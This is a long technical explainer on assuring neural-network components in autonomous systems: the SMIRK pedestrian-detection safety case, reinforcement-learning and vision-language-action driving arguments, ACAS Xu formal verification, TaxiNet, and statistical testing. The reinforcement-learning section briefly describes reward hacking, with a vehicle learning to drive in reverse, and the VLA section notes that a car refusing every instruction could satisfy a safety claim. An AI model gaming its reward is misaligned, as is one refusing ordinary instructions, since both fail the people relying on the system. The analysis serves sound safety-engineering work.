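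The SMIRK team generated all its data in a commercial simulator, using eight human figures. Each figure crossed the road from either side at four speeds, seven angles and ten distances, and walked or ran along the road at four speeds and seven sideways offsets. That makes 616 scenes per figure and 4,928 in all. Another 100 scenes show simple shapes, such as cones, crossing the road. The simulator supplied the exact outline of every pedestrian, which avoided manual labelling errors.

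The team divided the images by figure, so that no person in the training images appears in the test images:

| Data set | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business-casual clothes, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

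This split is much better than dividing the frames at random, which would put nearly identical frames on both sides, but it leaves the training data unbalanced. To show that the collection was balanced, Borg and colleagues compared it with Swedish accident statistics. Children make up 12.5% of SMIRK's figures and 12% of pedestrian deaths in those statistics. But the network trained only on the development set, which has two men, one woman and no children.

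The size of the data set can also mislead, because the verification set's 208,884 images show three people on one kind of road in one kind of weather. The requirement for partly hidden pedestrians is also thinly tested. The only partial views the team tested separately are of people cut off by the edge of the picture. SMIRK's domain has no vans, so the tests don't include a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked one.

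### Learning

For the learning stage, the developers argue that they chose a suitable type of network and trained it sensibly, and they keep a log of their decisions. SMIRK uses an unmodified YOLOv5s, a widely used detector with about 7.5 million weights. Its developers trained the network from scratch, with ten passes through the development images.

Two of the choices affect safety directly. One is the confidence a detection needs before it counts. The team set this threshold at 0.448, which kept false positives on its validation images to the limit of 0.1%. On the internal test images, which came from the same simulator, the same threshold gave 0.42%, more than four times the limit.

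The other choice is what counts as a correct detection. The team divided the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap by the total area the two cover, and counted a score of at least 0.5 as correct. A box that contains only part of a pedestrian can score 0.4 and count as a false positive, even though braking would be right. A false positive in SMIRK is therefore not necessarily a false alarm, and Borg and colleagues report that project members needed time to get used to this.

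### Rejecting unfamiliar objects

The extra network is an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers (1,024 here) and then tries to rebuild it. Having trained on the development images, it should rebuild a familiar object well and an unfamiliar one badly. SMIRK rejects the object if the mean squared difference between the original pixels x and the rebuilt pixels x′ is too large:

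(1/n) · Σ(x − x′)² > 0.004

This makes it a run-time monitor, a component that checks the network or its inputs during operation and can trigger a safe response. The team first gave it the whole image. That version showed promise at detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone changed too few pixels for it to detect. The final version receives only the area around the detected object, stretched to the average proportions of a pedestrian. It does not run for objects closer than 10 m, where it proved unreliable.

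This monitor receives an image only after the detector has found a pedestrian, so it can cancel braking but cannot reveal a pedestrian the detector missed. Once it rejects an object, that object stays rejected whatever later frames show, so it cannot correct itself if it wrongly rejects a pedestrian at the first alert.

### Verification

The developers must now show that the network meets its requirements on data not used in its development. Paterson and colleagues want people outside the development team to do this and to deliberately choose difficult cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog at dusk. For SMIRK, engineers from another company in the project ran the tests. The images were new to the network but not especially adversarial, since they came from the same 616 scenes with different figures.

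| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The percentages in the first row are too low because the team divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian. The complete system found the pedestrian in about 98% of the images that contained one. The largest position error was 12.8 cm, well within the limit.

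The detector alone produces too many false positives, and the autoencoder corrects this by rejecting every cube and pyramid. But the autoencoder also pushes the share of sequences with two or more misses (the fourth row) over its limit, to 2.3%. The written requirement allows 1%, while the results table in the safety case uses a limit of 3% and records a pass. Either the limit changed without an explanation or someone made a mistake. In both cases the system does not meet the requirement as written, yet the independent verification concluded that it met all requirements.

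The breakdown by distance and figure shows where the extra misses came from.

| Group | Images | Misses, detector alone | Misses, with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 m | 92,592 | 165 | 2,927 |
| 50 to 80 m | 65,474 | 45 | 45 |
| Beyond 80 m | 50,818 | 4,045 | 4,045 |
| Woman in business clothes | 69,291 | 74 | 87 |
| Construction worker | 69,292 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Child | 69,301 | 4,126 | 4,329 |

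Nearly all the children SMIRK misses are more than 80 m away, outside the required range. At 80 m, a child 1.2 m tall is only about 13 pixels high in SMIRK's camera image. Borg and colleagues considered children the most difficult group, so they tested detection of children separately. They found that SMIRK met the limits, missing 0.81% of children within 50 m.

The construction worker is the greater worry because SMIRK missed him in about 8.5% of his roughly 30,700 images within 50 m (each figure has about as many), which is above the 7% limit. The detector found him almost every time, but the autoencoder then rejected him about 2,500 times, all within 50 m, presumably because his work clothes look unlike anything in the development images. SMIRK's requirements say that appearance must not matter, but the average miss rate of 3.2% does not show this difference between figures.

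This would be a danger at lower speeds, or when someone steps into the road late. Above 45 km/h, the four-second alert normally comes when the pedestrian is more than 50 m away, and the autoencoder rejected no one at that distance. Road workers are also more likely than most people to be standing in the road.

### Deployment

The last stage checks whether the network still meets its requirements inside the vehicle. The vehicle's computer often needs a compressed version of the network, with weights stored less precisely, so in the stop-sign example the team repeats its verification tests on the actual hardware. AMLAS also calls for monitoring in service, in case the assumptions made during development stop being true.

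SMIRK was never installed in a vehicle, so its team tested the complete system in the simulator. They listed 2,430 combinations of pedestrian, position, speed and angle, and picked 25 scenes that together contain every pair of values. Another 13 scenes had shapes instead of people. The car braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes, and the results were the same when the team randomly varied the scenes' numerical values by up to 10%. The system passed all four scenes with the construction worker. Processing an image took at most 51.6 ms, within the 100 ms limit.

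The car still hit the pedestrian in 2 of the 25 scenes. Both count as passes because the test was whether the car started to brake. In one, the pedestrian was 15 m away and the car slowed from 11 m/s to 3.1 m/s before impact. In the other, a pedestrian 20 m away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car hit them at 15.99 m/s. The second result is odd because they had about a second before they met, enough for firm braking of 7 m/s² to cut the car's speed by about 7 m/s. The recorded delay between the radar alert and the braking was zero, but the alert itself may have come late. The published figures aren't enough to determine what happened, and a reviewer should want an explanation before accepting the pass.

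When SMIRK rejects an object, its safe response is to do nothing and leave the driver in control, but an unmanned vehicle has no driver. Driving on towards a cube in the road counts as correct behaviour for SMIRK, even though the cube is an obstacle, because its designers assume that other systems in the car will deal with it. A drone that applied the same rule to a crane would fly into it.

### How much of the case rests on judgement

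AI Sweden, which hosts the images, describes the argument and its 34 items on its page *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets* as proof that the component has achieved its safety goals. That is too strong, because some of the evidence rests on the team's judgement rather than on measurement.

| Stage | Measured | Judged |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Nothing | Which hazards exist and how severe they are |
| Requirements | That SMIRK can achieve the limits | That the limits are strict enough |
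| Data | The spread of distances, positions and box shapes | That eight figures and five shapes are enough |
| Learning | Internal test results | The choice of network, threshold and score |
| Verification | Results on 208,884 images | That these images represent service |
| Deployment | Braking in 38 scenes and their variants | That the scenes are the right ones and the driver will take over |

The measurements are precise and repeatable, but only the right-hand column connects them to safety. Even the final verdict on the two main safety requirements was reached by the paper's first three authors in an online meeting. Judgement is unavoidable here, and Paterson and colleagues list how to set the metrics and how to justify the data criteria among their open questions. Outsiders can disagree because the team published its full results, and only those results reveal the 1% limit and the construction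 worker.

### What the simulator leaves out

Borg and colleagues acknowledge the simulator's limits. The scenery barely varies apart from drifting clouds, and nothing appears on the road unless the team puts it there. The network has learned to tell people from cylinders and empty road, but it has never had to tell them from deer, road signs, bushes or shadows. The false-positive rate of 0.015% is therefore very weak evidence of how the detector would perform on a real country road, where it would meet many objects that the simulator lacks.

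The simulated radar is simpler still, with the same signal for every pedestrian and the signal of a plain sphere for every shape. The network runs only after a radar alert, so a real radar that detected a child late would delay everything that follows. The camera images also come from a stationary car, without vibration, dirt or the dip of the bonnet under braking. The car does move in the system tests, but they use the same simulator, and the team had found earlier that similar scenes can give considerably different results in two simulators.

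The results are good evidence that the design can work and that the software does what its developers intended, but weak evidence about the failure rate on a road. Borg and colleagues expect the requirements to still apply to a real car, and the data and deployment stages to change most. Widening the domain requires new data even in the simulator. The later MoreSMIRK dataset adds 104 sequences just to cover several pedestrians crossing at once.

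### Networks that learn from rewards

SMIRK's network learned from labelled images, but a network that learns to steer by trial and reward has no fixed set of images to inspect, because its own actions determine what it encounters. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to such networks as AMLAS-RL. Three plans replace the three data sets. The developers write a training plan and an internal test plan, and a separate team writes a verification plan that the developers do not see. The four data criteria then apply to the simulator. For instance, its physics must be accurate, and training must cover enough different situations.

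The requirements must also change to describe whole sequences, such as reaching the goal without a collision, because a single steering command is rarely safe or unsafe in itself. The reward needs its own scrutiny because a network may learn to collect points in a way that nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a delivery vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could affect its load.

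The worked example is a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, while avoiding one obstacle and limiting its time in eight unsafe zones. It passed the developers' tests. The verification team then ran 500 trials with random starts and 250 that began close to the obstacle.

| Measure | Limit | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that reach the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
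| Average time in unsafe zones | 20 steps | 15.5 steps | 23.5 steps |
| Trials that end in a collision | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Two requirements fail in the harder trials, so the team must revise its plans. The method worked as intended, since random starts alone would have produced a pass. However, the success rates are so close to 60% that chance could account for either result. The second row has a more basic flaw because it reports an average. The requirement is that the vehicle never spends more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, and many trials could go well over that limit even with an average of 15.5.

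Someone should also check the reward line by line, because the printed formulas contain two apparent errors. The reward subtracts a penalty that is already negative, so as written the vehicle gains 10 points for hitting the obstacle. The condition for reaching the goal uses the state number for a collision. The sensible results suggest that these are misprints rather than software faults, but a safety case that contained them would not accurately describe the vehicle that was tested.

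### Vehicles that follow instructions in words

Some newer driving models, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images and a passenger's instructions, and produce driving commands and a commentary on what they are doing. A passenger may tell the car to reverse while someone is standing behind it, which is a hazard that SMIRK does not have.

Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, offer two reusable argument templates for such models. One supports the claim that the vehicle rejects dangerous instructions, and the other that it accepts adequate ones. Both are necessary, because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first claim without being able to complete a trip. To identify dangerous and adequate instructions, they consider nine situations, including intersections, overtaking and reversing. For each situation,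 they record the harm a dangerous instruction could cause, as in an ordinary hazard analysis, and the expected outcome of a safe one.

The safety case built from the templates for SimLingo, a camera-based model that drives in the CARLA simulator, is partial. It leaves ambiguous instructions, malicious instructions and inconsistencies in what the model perceives to future work, and these are probably the hardest parts. An instruction such as "Pull over here" may be safe at one moment and dangerous two seconds later. To refuse an instruction to reverse when someone is behind the car, the model must first detect that person, so the new claims depend on the same kind of evidence about detection that SMIRK's team had to collect.

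The procedure for building the case also encourages the bias that Leveson warned about. For each claim at the bottom of the argument, the analyst searches the system's documents for supporting evidence. The procedure doesn't include a search for evidence against the claim, such as a log of instructions that the model should have refused but didn't.

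## Can a network be proved never to steer into an obstacle?

Tests such as SMIRK's cover only the inputs someone tries. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Researchers have proved such properties for small networks that receive a few numbers about another aircraft and choose a manoeuvre. For some of these networks, they have also proved that the two aircraft never come dangerously close, provided both move as assumed. Proofs about networks that work from camera images are much weaker.

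### ACAS Xu and its 45 networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers calculated a score for each possible response to a huge number of encounters and stored the scores in tables that take up more than 2 GB. That is a lot for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the tables. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the version that became the standard test case for methods that prove properties of neural networks, a set of 45 networks that together need less than 3 MB.

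The system has seven inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder;
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the drone's heading;
- the intruder's heading, relative to the drone's;
- the drone's speed;
- the intruder's speed;
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation;
- the previous advisory.

The last two inputs select one of the 45 networks (nine time intervals times five advisories), and that network receives the other five inputs. It scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5° per second and a strong turn is 3° per second. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers containing a total of 300 ReLUs (functions that turn negative values into zero).

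Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. That is weak evidence for a network, because its output could be wrong at any point between the simulated ones.

### How a solver covers every input

A tiny network shows how a program can check infinitely many inputs. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

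Suppose safety requires y to stay below 1.5. The simplest method tracks the range of each quantity. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The second ReLU has the same range, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement. It allows both ReLUs to equal 1 at once, which cannot happen because they depend on the same two inputs.

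Splitting the problem into cases solves this. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second ReLU outputs zero and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ is smaller, the first ReLU outputs zero and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the true maximum is 1 and the requirement holds.

Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, avoids most of these. It uses a standard algorithm for linear inequalities to search for an input that violates the property. It temporarily allows ReLUs to have wrong values, repairs them one by one, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repairing it five times. After splits on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others. Engineers can examine any violating input the search finds.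 If the search ends without finding one, the property is proved.

### What Reluplex proved in 2017

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on most of the 45 networks and some on only one.

| Situation | Required output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder | Score for "clear of conflict" below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
| Similar | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 |
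| Intruder directly ahead (two properties) | Never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Proved for 1 network |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | No answer in time |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Violated |
| Three other regions | Consistent advisories | Proved for 1 network each |

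The completed runs took about ten days of computing in total. The violation in the second-to-last row confirmed a disagreement between network and table that had already appeared in simulations. The team planned to retrain the network.

By contrast, the researchers later judged the 35 violations in the second row acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so they may keep advising a turn when the intruder is already far away. The researchers may well be right, but a safety case needs a written justification for dropping a requirement after the network has failed it.

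### Solvers in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools handled the same ten properties. The organisers ran the first four properties on all 45 networks and the rest on one network each, making 186 problems with a time limit of 116 seconds per problem. Three tools solved all 186, proving 139 and finding violations in 47. Each therefore took at most six hours to solve the set, which includes every problem Reluplex had left open. In the previous year's contest, the fastest tools solved typical ACAS Xu problems in one to three seconds (*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

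Graphics processors account for some of the speed, and better bounds for much of the rest. The leading tools keep each bound as a formula in the inputs instead of a plain number. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never exceeds (z + 1)/2, the straight line joining its end values. In the tiny network this gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, and the method finds the true maximum without splitting into cases. In larger networks the bounds are looser, so the tools still have to split into cases, but less often.

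Solvers are software too, and can be wrong. Across the main benchmarks, the organisers counted 1,135 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from eight of the 13 tools, 955 of them from one early prototype. The overall winner gave one wrong answer, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning AI wrote the code from their instructions. Rounding can also cause errors, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that Reluplex's results are not strictly guaranteed because it uses ordinary computer arithmetic. A developer can reduce these risks by running two independent solvers. It would be better for solvers to output a full proof that a small separate program can check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the competition.

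### From one advisory to a whole encounter

A network could satisfy all ten properties and still cause a collision, for example by advising left one second and right the next. To rule that out, a proof has to cover the whole encounter in closed loop.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, produced such proofs for two simplified open-source systems modelled on early versions of the ACAS X family. VerticalCAS advises climbs and descents, and HorizontalCAS advises turns. The aim was to show that no encounter leads to a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are within 500 ft (152 m) horizontally and 100 ft (30 m) vertically at the same time. The method works as follows:

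1. Divide all possible encounters into small cells, each covering a narrow range of positions, headings or climb rates.
2. For each cell, use a solver to find every advisory that the network could give anywhere in it.
3. For each of those advisories, calculate everywhere the aircraft could be one second later, given limits on how they accelerate or turn.
4. Mark every cell that this region touches, and repeat the calculation from the marked cells.
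5. Stop if a marked cell contains a near collision, or if the set of marked cells no longer changes. In the second case the proof holds for all future time.

The method treats an advisory found in one corner of a cell as possible throughout the cell, so it marks as possible some situations that could never occur. If it finds no near collision, none is possible under the assumptions, but if it finds one, the real system may still be safe.

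| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 9 | 40 |
| Cells | 653,600 | 74.1 million |
| Questions put to the solver | 52.5 million | 14.8 billion |
| Processor time for the solver | 5.5 hours | 227 hours |
| Assumed intruder | Flies level | Flies straight at 185 ft/s, with the drone at 200 ft/s |
| Proved separation | 390 ft (119 m) vertically when horizontal separation is first lost | 1,046 ft (319 m) horizontally |

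Julian and Kochenderfer then relaxed the assumptions until the proofs failed. The VerticalCAS proof held for accelerations up to 5 ft/s² above or below the assumed limits, though the separation shrank to 101 ft, and it failed at 6 ft/s². The HorizontalCAS proof failed when the aircraft could deviate even slightly from the assumed turn rates. With networks trained to alert more readily, the proof held for deviations of 0.2° per second, but those networks issued alerts more often.

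The VerticalCAS proof also failed when the pilot took three seconds to respond, because the network kept reversing its advice while the pilot was still following the old advice. The proof succeeded again once a rule prohibited a second reversal. For HorizontalCAS, the researchers found no proof when the position estimate could be wrong by 5%, or when both aircraft flew at the same speed. Both conditions are ordinary, since a single-camera distance estimate can easily be wrong by more than 5%, and two delivery drones of the same model would normally cruise at the same speed.

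Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, object that this method checks the aircraft only once a second and could miss a near collision between checks. The gap is harmless for the main HorizontalCAS result, because the aircraft close at no more than 385 ft/s and are never more than half a second from a check, so their separation cannot fall below about 850 ft. The objection does affect the weakest VerticalCAS result, whose margin is only 1 ft, because an aircraft climbing at 2,500 ft per minute covers 21 ft in half a second.

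Clavière and colleagues analysed the 45-network ACAS Xu in continuous time. They assumed the intruder appears 8,000 ft (2.4 km) away at the same altitude and flies straight at 600 ft/s, while the drone flies at 700 ft/s. In about 12 days of computing, they proved safety for 90.3% of the possible starting positions and headings. The share was about 75% when the intruder approached from ahead on the left or right, and 85% to 100% elsewhere. The unproved starts may all be safe, and real encounters may not be spread evenly over the possible ones, so the 90.3% is not a success rate. A safety case could claim proof for the 90.3% but would need other evidence, or a different controller, for the rest.

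### Stationary objects and safety certificates

*Case Study* (2020) applies this kind of proof to an unmanned underwater vehicle whose network has to avoid a stationary object in its path. The researchers modelled the vehicle as four connected components and calculated the exact set of outputs that each could produce. They used star sets, which describe regions in a form that a program can pass through a network's layers with little computation. They tried four scenarios and concluded that the method is efficient enough for real systems. Exact sets avoid some of the false alarms that cells produce, and because the object is stationary, the analysis needs no assumption about how an intruder moves. But it covers only the starting conditions in those scenarios.

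A newer approach replaces the step-by-step calculation with a safety certificate, a second network that marks a set of states as safe. A solver has to prove that every marked state satisfies the safety limits and that from every marked state the vehicle moves to another marked state. If it proves both, a vehicle that starts in the set stays safe forever. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 12 such problems, proving six certificates correct and finding faults in the other six. These were standard control tasks described by two to six numbers, much simpler than flying a drone among trees.

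### Building a rule into the network

A developer can build a network that cannot break a given rule, instead of checking a finished one. For VerticalCAS, a useful rule is that every advisory must leave at least one later advisory that could prevent a near collision. Mell, Brown and colleagues (2020) report in *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* that earlier researchers had found thousands of inputs for which the VerticalCAS networks broke this rule.

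Mell and colleagues combine several predictors and weight them according to the input. Where the rule applies, any predictor that could break it gets a weight of exactly zero, so the rule holds whatever the network has learned, even before training. In one test, an ordinary network broke the rule for 0.22% of inputs, while the new design never broke it and was nearly as accurate (96.7% versus 96.9%).

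The designer still has to describe mathematically where the rule applies and which outputs it allows. Each added rule can also double the number of predictors, though many combinations of rules never occur.

### Safety Nets: storing the network's mistakes

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, German Aerospace Center, August 2026) takes a more direct approach. The original decision table has a finite number of grid points, so a program can test the network at every one. Wherever the network disagrees with the table, the program stores the correct advisory in a second, smaller table. In flight, the system rounds the current encounter to the nearest grid point and looks up that point in the smaller table. It uses the stored advisory if there is one and the network otherwise.

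The combined system therefore gives the original table's advisory at every grid point. The researchers tested the networks on their training data, which is sensible here because the networks only have to memorise a known table, though it would normally be a serious mistake. They applied the method to HCAS and VCAS, their versions of HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
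| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the network is correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the table of mistakes | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB or more that a full ACAS X table needs. That comparison overstates the memory saved, because HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems. One byte can encode an advisory, so a plain list of the correct advisory at every grid point would take about 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the Safety Nets take. Christensen and colleagues estimate that tighter storage would shrink the VCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB. The method could save more memory on the full ACAS Xu, which has roughly 1.2 billion grid points in each part of its table, but nobody has yet shown this.

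The guarantee also holds only at the grid points. HCAS divides the full circle of directions into 41 values, which are 9° apart if evenly spaced. Rounding to the nearest value could misplace an intruder 10,000 ft away by up to 785 ft sideways, more than the 500 ft that defines a near collision. The original tables reduce this problem by blending the scores of neighbouring points. An earlier version of the Safety Net instead used solvers to prove agreement throughout 304,000 boxes, including the space between grid points. That proof covered only one pair of speeds and only aircraft that had already lost vertical separation.

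HCAS assumes that both aircraft fly at exactly 200 ft/s. The standards for the real system cover speeds up to 600 knots, about five times as fast. Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove HorizontalCAS safe when both aircraft fly at the same speed, so their closed-loop proof does not apply to HCAS.

Agreement with the table doesn't make the system safe either. The table's designers weighed the risk of collision against needless alerts, using assumed probabilities for how aircraft move, and a Safety Net copies any mistake they made. A network can also be safe without fully matching its table. The VerticalCAS networks that Julian and Kochenderfer proved safe agree with their table only 94.9% of the time. A safety case needs separate evidence that the network matches the table and that following the table avoids collisions.

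### Why cameras are harder

For ACAS Xu, "the intruder is directly ahead" is a simple condition on an angle, but no comparable formula identifies the images that contain a wire. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, point out that researchers have no agreed formal definition of correctness for networks that process images. There are also 256 to the power of 1,800,000 possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels, and nearly all of them are random speckle that no camera would record.

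What solvers can prove is that small changes to a particular image do not change the network's answer. The 2026 competition included several such tasks:

- On a cut-down object detector with images of 52 by 52 pixels, the best tool proved 66 of 72 cases.
- On networks that recognise indoor objects for a robot, the best tools proved 93 of 100 cases and found violations in six. The permitted camera movements were tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a drone at 15 m/s covers in less than a millionth of a second.
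- One network, trained specially to make proof easier, classified 83.5% of small colour photographs correctly. With pixel changes of up to 2 steps out of 255, the solver could guarantee a correct answer for only 66%.

Proofs like these can rule out some deceptive patterns, but they do little to rule out missed obstacles. If the network misses a wire in the original image, the proof may only show that it also misses the wire in every similar image. Fog changes an image by far more than two brightness steps. To cover larger changes, some researchers put a second network in front of the first to generate altered images, and prove that the first network's answer stays correct for every image the second can generate. Several tools solved all 72 such problems in the competition, but the images were handwritten digits, and the proof covers only the alterations that the second network has learned.

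Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest dividing the proof instead. Engineers assume that the network's errors stay within a stated limit, and prove that the rest of the vehicle is safe whenever they do. The delivery drone, for example, needs 25.5 m to stop at 15 m/s, and its network must report distances to within 10%. If the planner brakes when the reported distance falls to 30 m, the true distance is at least 30/1.1 = 27.3 m, so the drone stops with at least 1.8 m to spare. To keep the full 4.5 m of clearance, the planner has to brake at a reported 33 m. With errors of up to 20%, braking at a reported 30 m could leave only 25 m, and the drone would hit the obstacle.

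This argument holds for every possible image, as long as the network stays within its 10%. For ACAS Xu, Păsăreanu and colleagues proved part of such an assumption. They grouped known encounters into clusters and used Reluplex to show that the advisory was the same throughout each of 125 regions, and that particular wrong advisories never occurred in another 52. For a camera network, engineers usually have to estimate from tests how often the assumption fails.

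### TaxiNet: proof with a model of the errors

TaxiNet is a network that helps an aircraft taxi along a runway. From the images of a camera on the right wing, it estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, p, and its heading error, θ. The setup in *SAVER* (2024) has a simple controller that turns these into a steering angle:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

For an aircraft 5 m off the line with a heading error of 10°, the controller sets a steering angle of −8.1°. TaxiNet has the same chain of camera, network, controller and movement as a drone that avoids obstacles. It does not detect obstacles itself, so the equivalent of a collision is leaving the runway.

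*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) replaces the camera and the network with a table of error probabilities. The researchers ran the network, TaxiNet, on 11,108 images with known positions, which they sorted into five bands across the runway. The network chose the correct band for 62% of the images and the correct heading range, out of three, for 70%. The table shows how often it chose each band.

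| True band | Images | Far, side A | Near, side A | Centre | Near, side B | Far, side B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far, side A | 398 | 25% | 36% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Near, side A | 2,693 | 0.4% | 37% | 63% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Centre | 4,084 | 0% | 1% | 84% | 15% | 0% |
| Near, side B | 3,304 | 0% | 0.1% | 34% | 66% | 0.2% |
| Far, side B | 629 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 40% | 36% |

With these probabilities, a computer can solve the closed-loop model exactly for the probability that the aircraft ever reaches the runway's edge. At each step, the model draws an estimate from the row for the true position, the controller steers accordingly, and the aircraft moves to a new position. The calculation covers every sequence of errors that the model allows, but it doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will never reach the edge.

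Its weak point is the assumption that each error depends only on the current position. Like missed detections, these errors can persist from frame to frame, for example because of glare or worn paint. An aircraft far out on side A appears central in 38% of images. If such errors persist, the chance of ten in a row could approach 38%, but the model gives about 1 in 15,000. The percentages are also estimates. With 398 images, the 25% in the first row could easily be 21% or 30%.

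*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) addresses part of this problem with a separate error table for each condition. When the aircraft was central and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet recognised this 964 times in bright scenes and reported one particular wrong heading 44 times. In dark scenes it was right 499 times and reported that wrong heading 621 times. A single table for both conditions would make the network look better in the dark than it is, and would ignore that darkness persists over time.

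The researchers divide a journey into stretches, each with its own conditions. They look for a limit ε such that if an aircraft's chance of failure is at most ε in one stretch, it is also at most ε in the next. A solver checks this for every combination of conditions in the model. If ε is 0.001, the chance of failure over 100 stretches is at most 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. The proof holds for any order of lighting changes, but it covers only conditions for which someone has measured an error table. It still assumes that errors within a stretch are independent.

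*SAVER* describes a method that keeps the real network in the loop and so avoids the error table. It simulates many runs with random disturbances and calculates how far the observed results could be from the true probabilities. The number of runs needed is

n = ln(2/β) / (2ε²)

where ε is the permitted error in the estimated probabilities and β is the chance that the guarantee is wrong. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, this gives 381 runs, however large the network is. Halving ε takes four times as many. The researchers added strong random noise to every pixel and started the aircraft 5 m off the centreline. They could not confirm that it would be within 1 m of the line after 100 m of taxiing in at least 90% of cases. A pass would have applied only to that starting position and that kind of noise, and a shadow across the centreline is not random noise.

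## How much testing shows that the network is safe enough?

Mathematical proof covers little of what a camera network does, so the failure rate in its safety case has to come from tests. The example delivery drone's collision limit means that its network may fail in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters. A run of 1,000 encounters without a failure would not show that the network meets this requirement, because a network with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of completing such a run.

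### Three thousand encounters without a failure

Suppose a network fails in a share p of encounters, and each encounter is an independent trial. The chance of n encounters without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants any network that breaks the requirement to have at most a 5% chance of passing:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p)

For small p this is close to 3/p. A limit of one failure in 1,000 encounters therefore needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure, and a limit of 10⁻⁶ collisions per flight hour needs about 3 million hours without a collision. A service with 6,000 ten-minute flights a day flies 1,000 hours a day. At 0.1 encounters per hour, it would meet 3,000 obstacles in a month but need more than eight years to fly 3 million hours.

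Passing gives 95% confidence, which means that a network worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It does not mean that the network has a 95% probability of meeting the requirement. The test also rejects many networks that meet the requirement. A network that fails in 1 in 3,000 encounters, a third of the permitted rate, passes only 37% of the time.

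A tester can allow for failures by running more trials. If one failure is allowed, the chance of seeing at most one must be no more than 5% when the true failure rate is p. This takes about 4.7/p trials, instead of the 3/p needed when no failures are allowed.

| Failures allowed | Encounters, for a limit of 1 in 1,000 | Flight hours, for a limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3.0 million |
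| 1 | 4,740 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6,300 | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 7,750 | 7.8 million |

The team has to choose a row before testing starts. If it plans for 3,000 encounters and extends the test to 4,740 only when it sees a failure, a network whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

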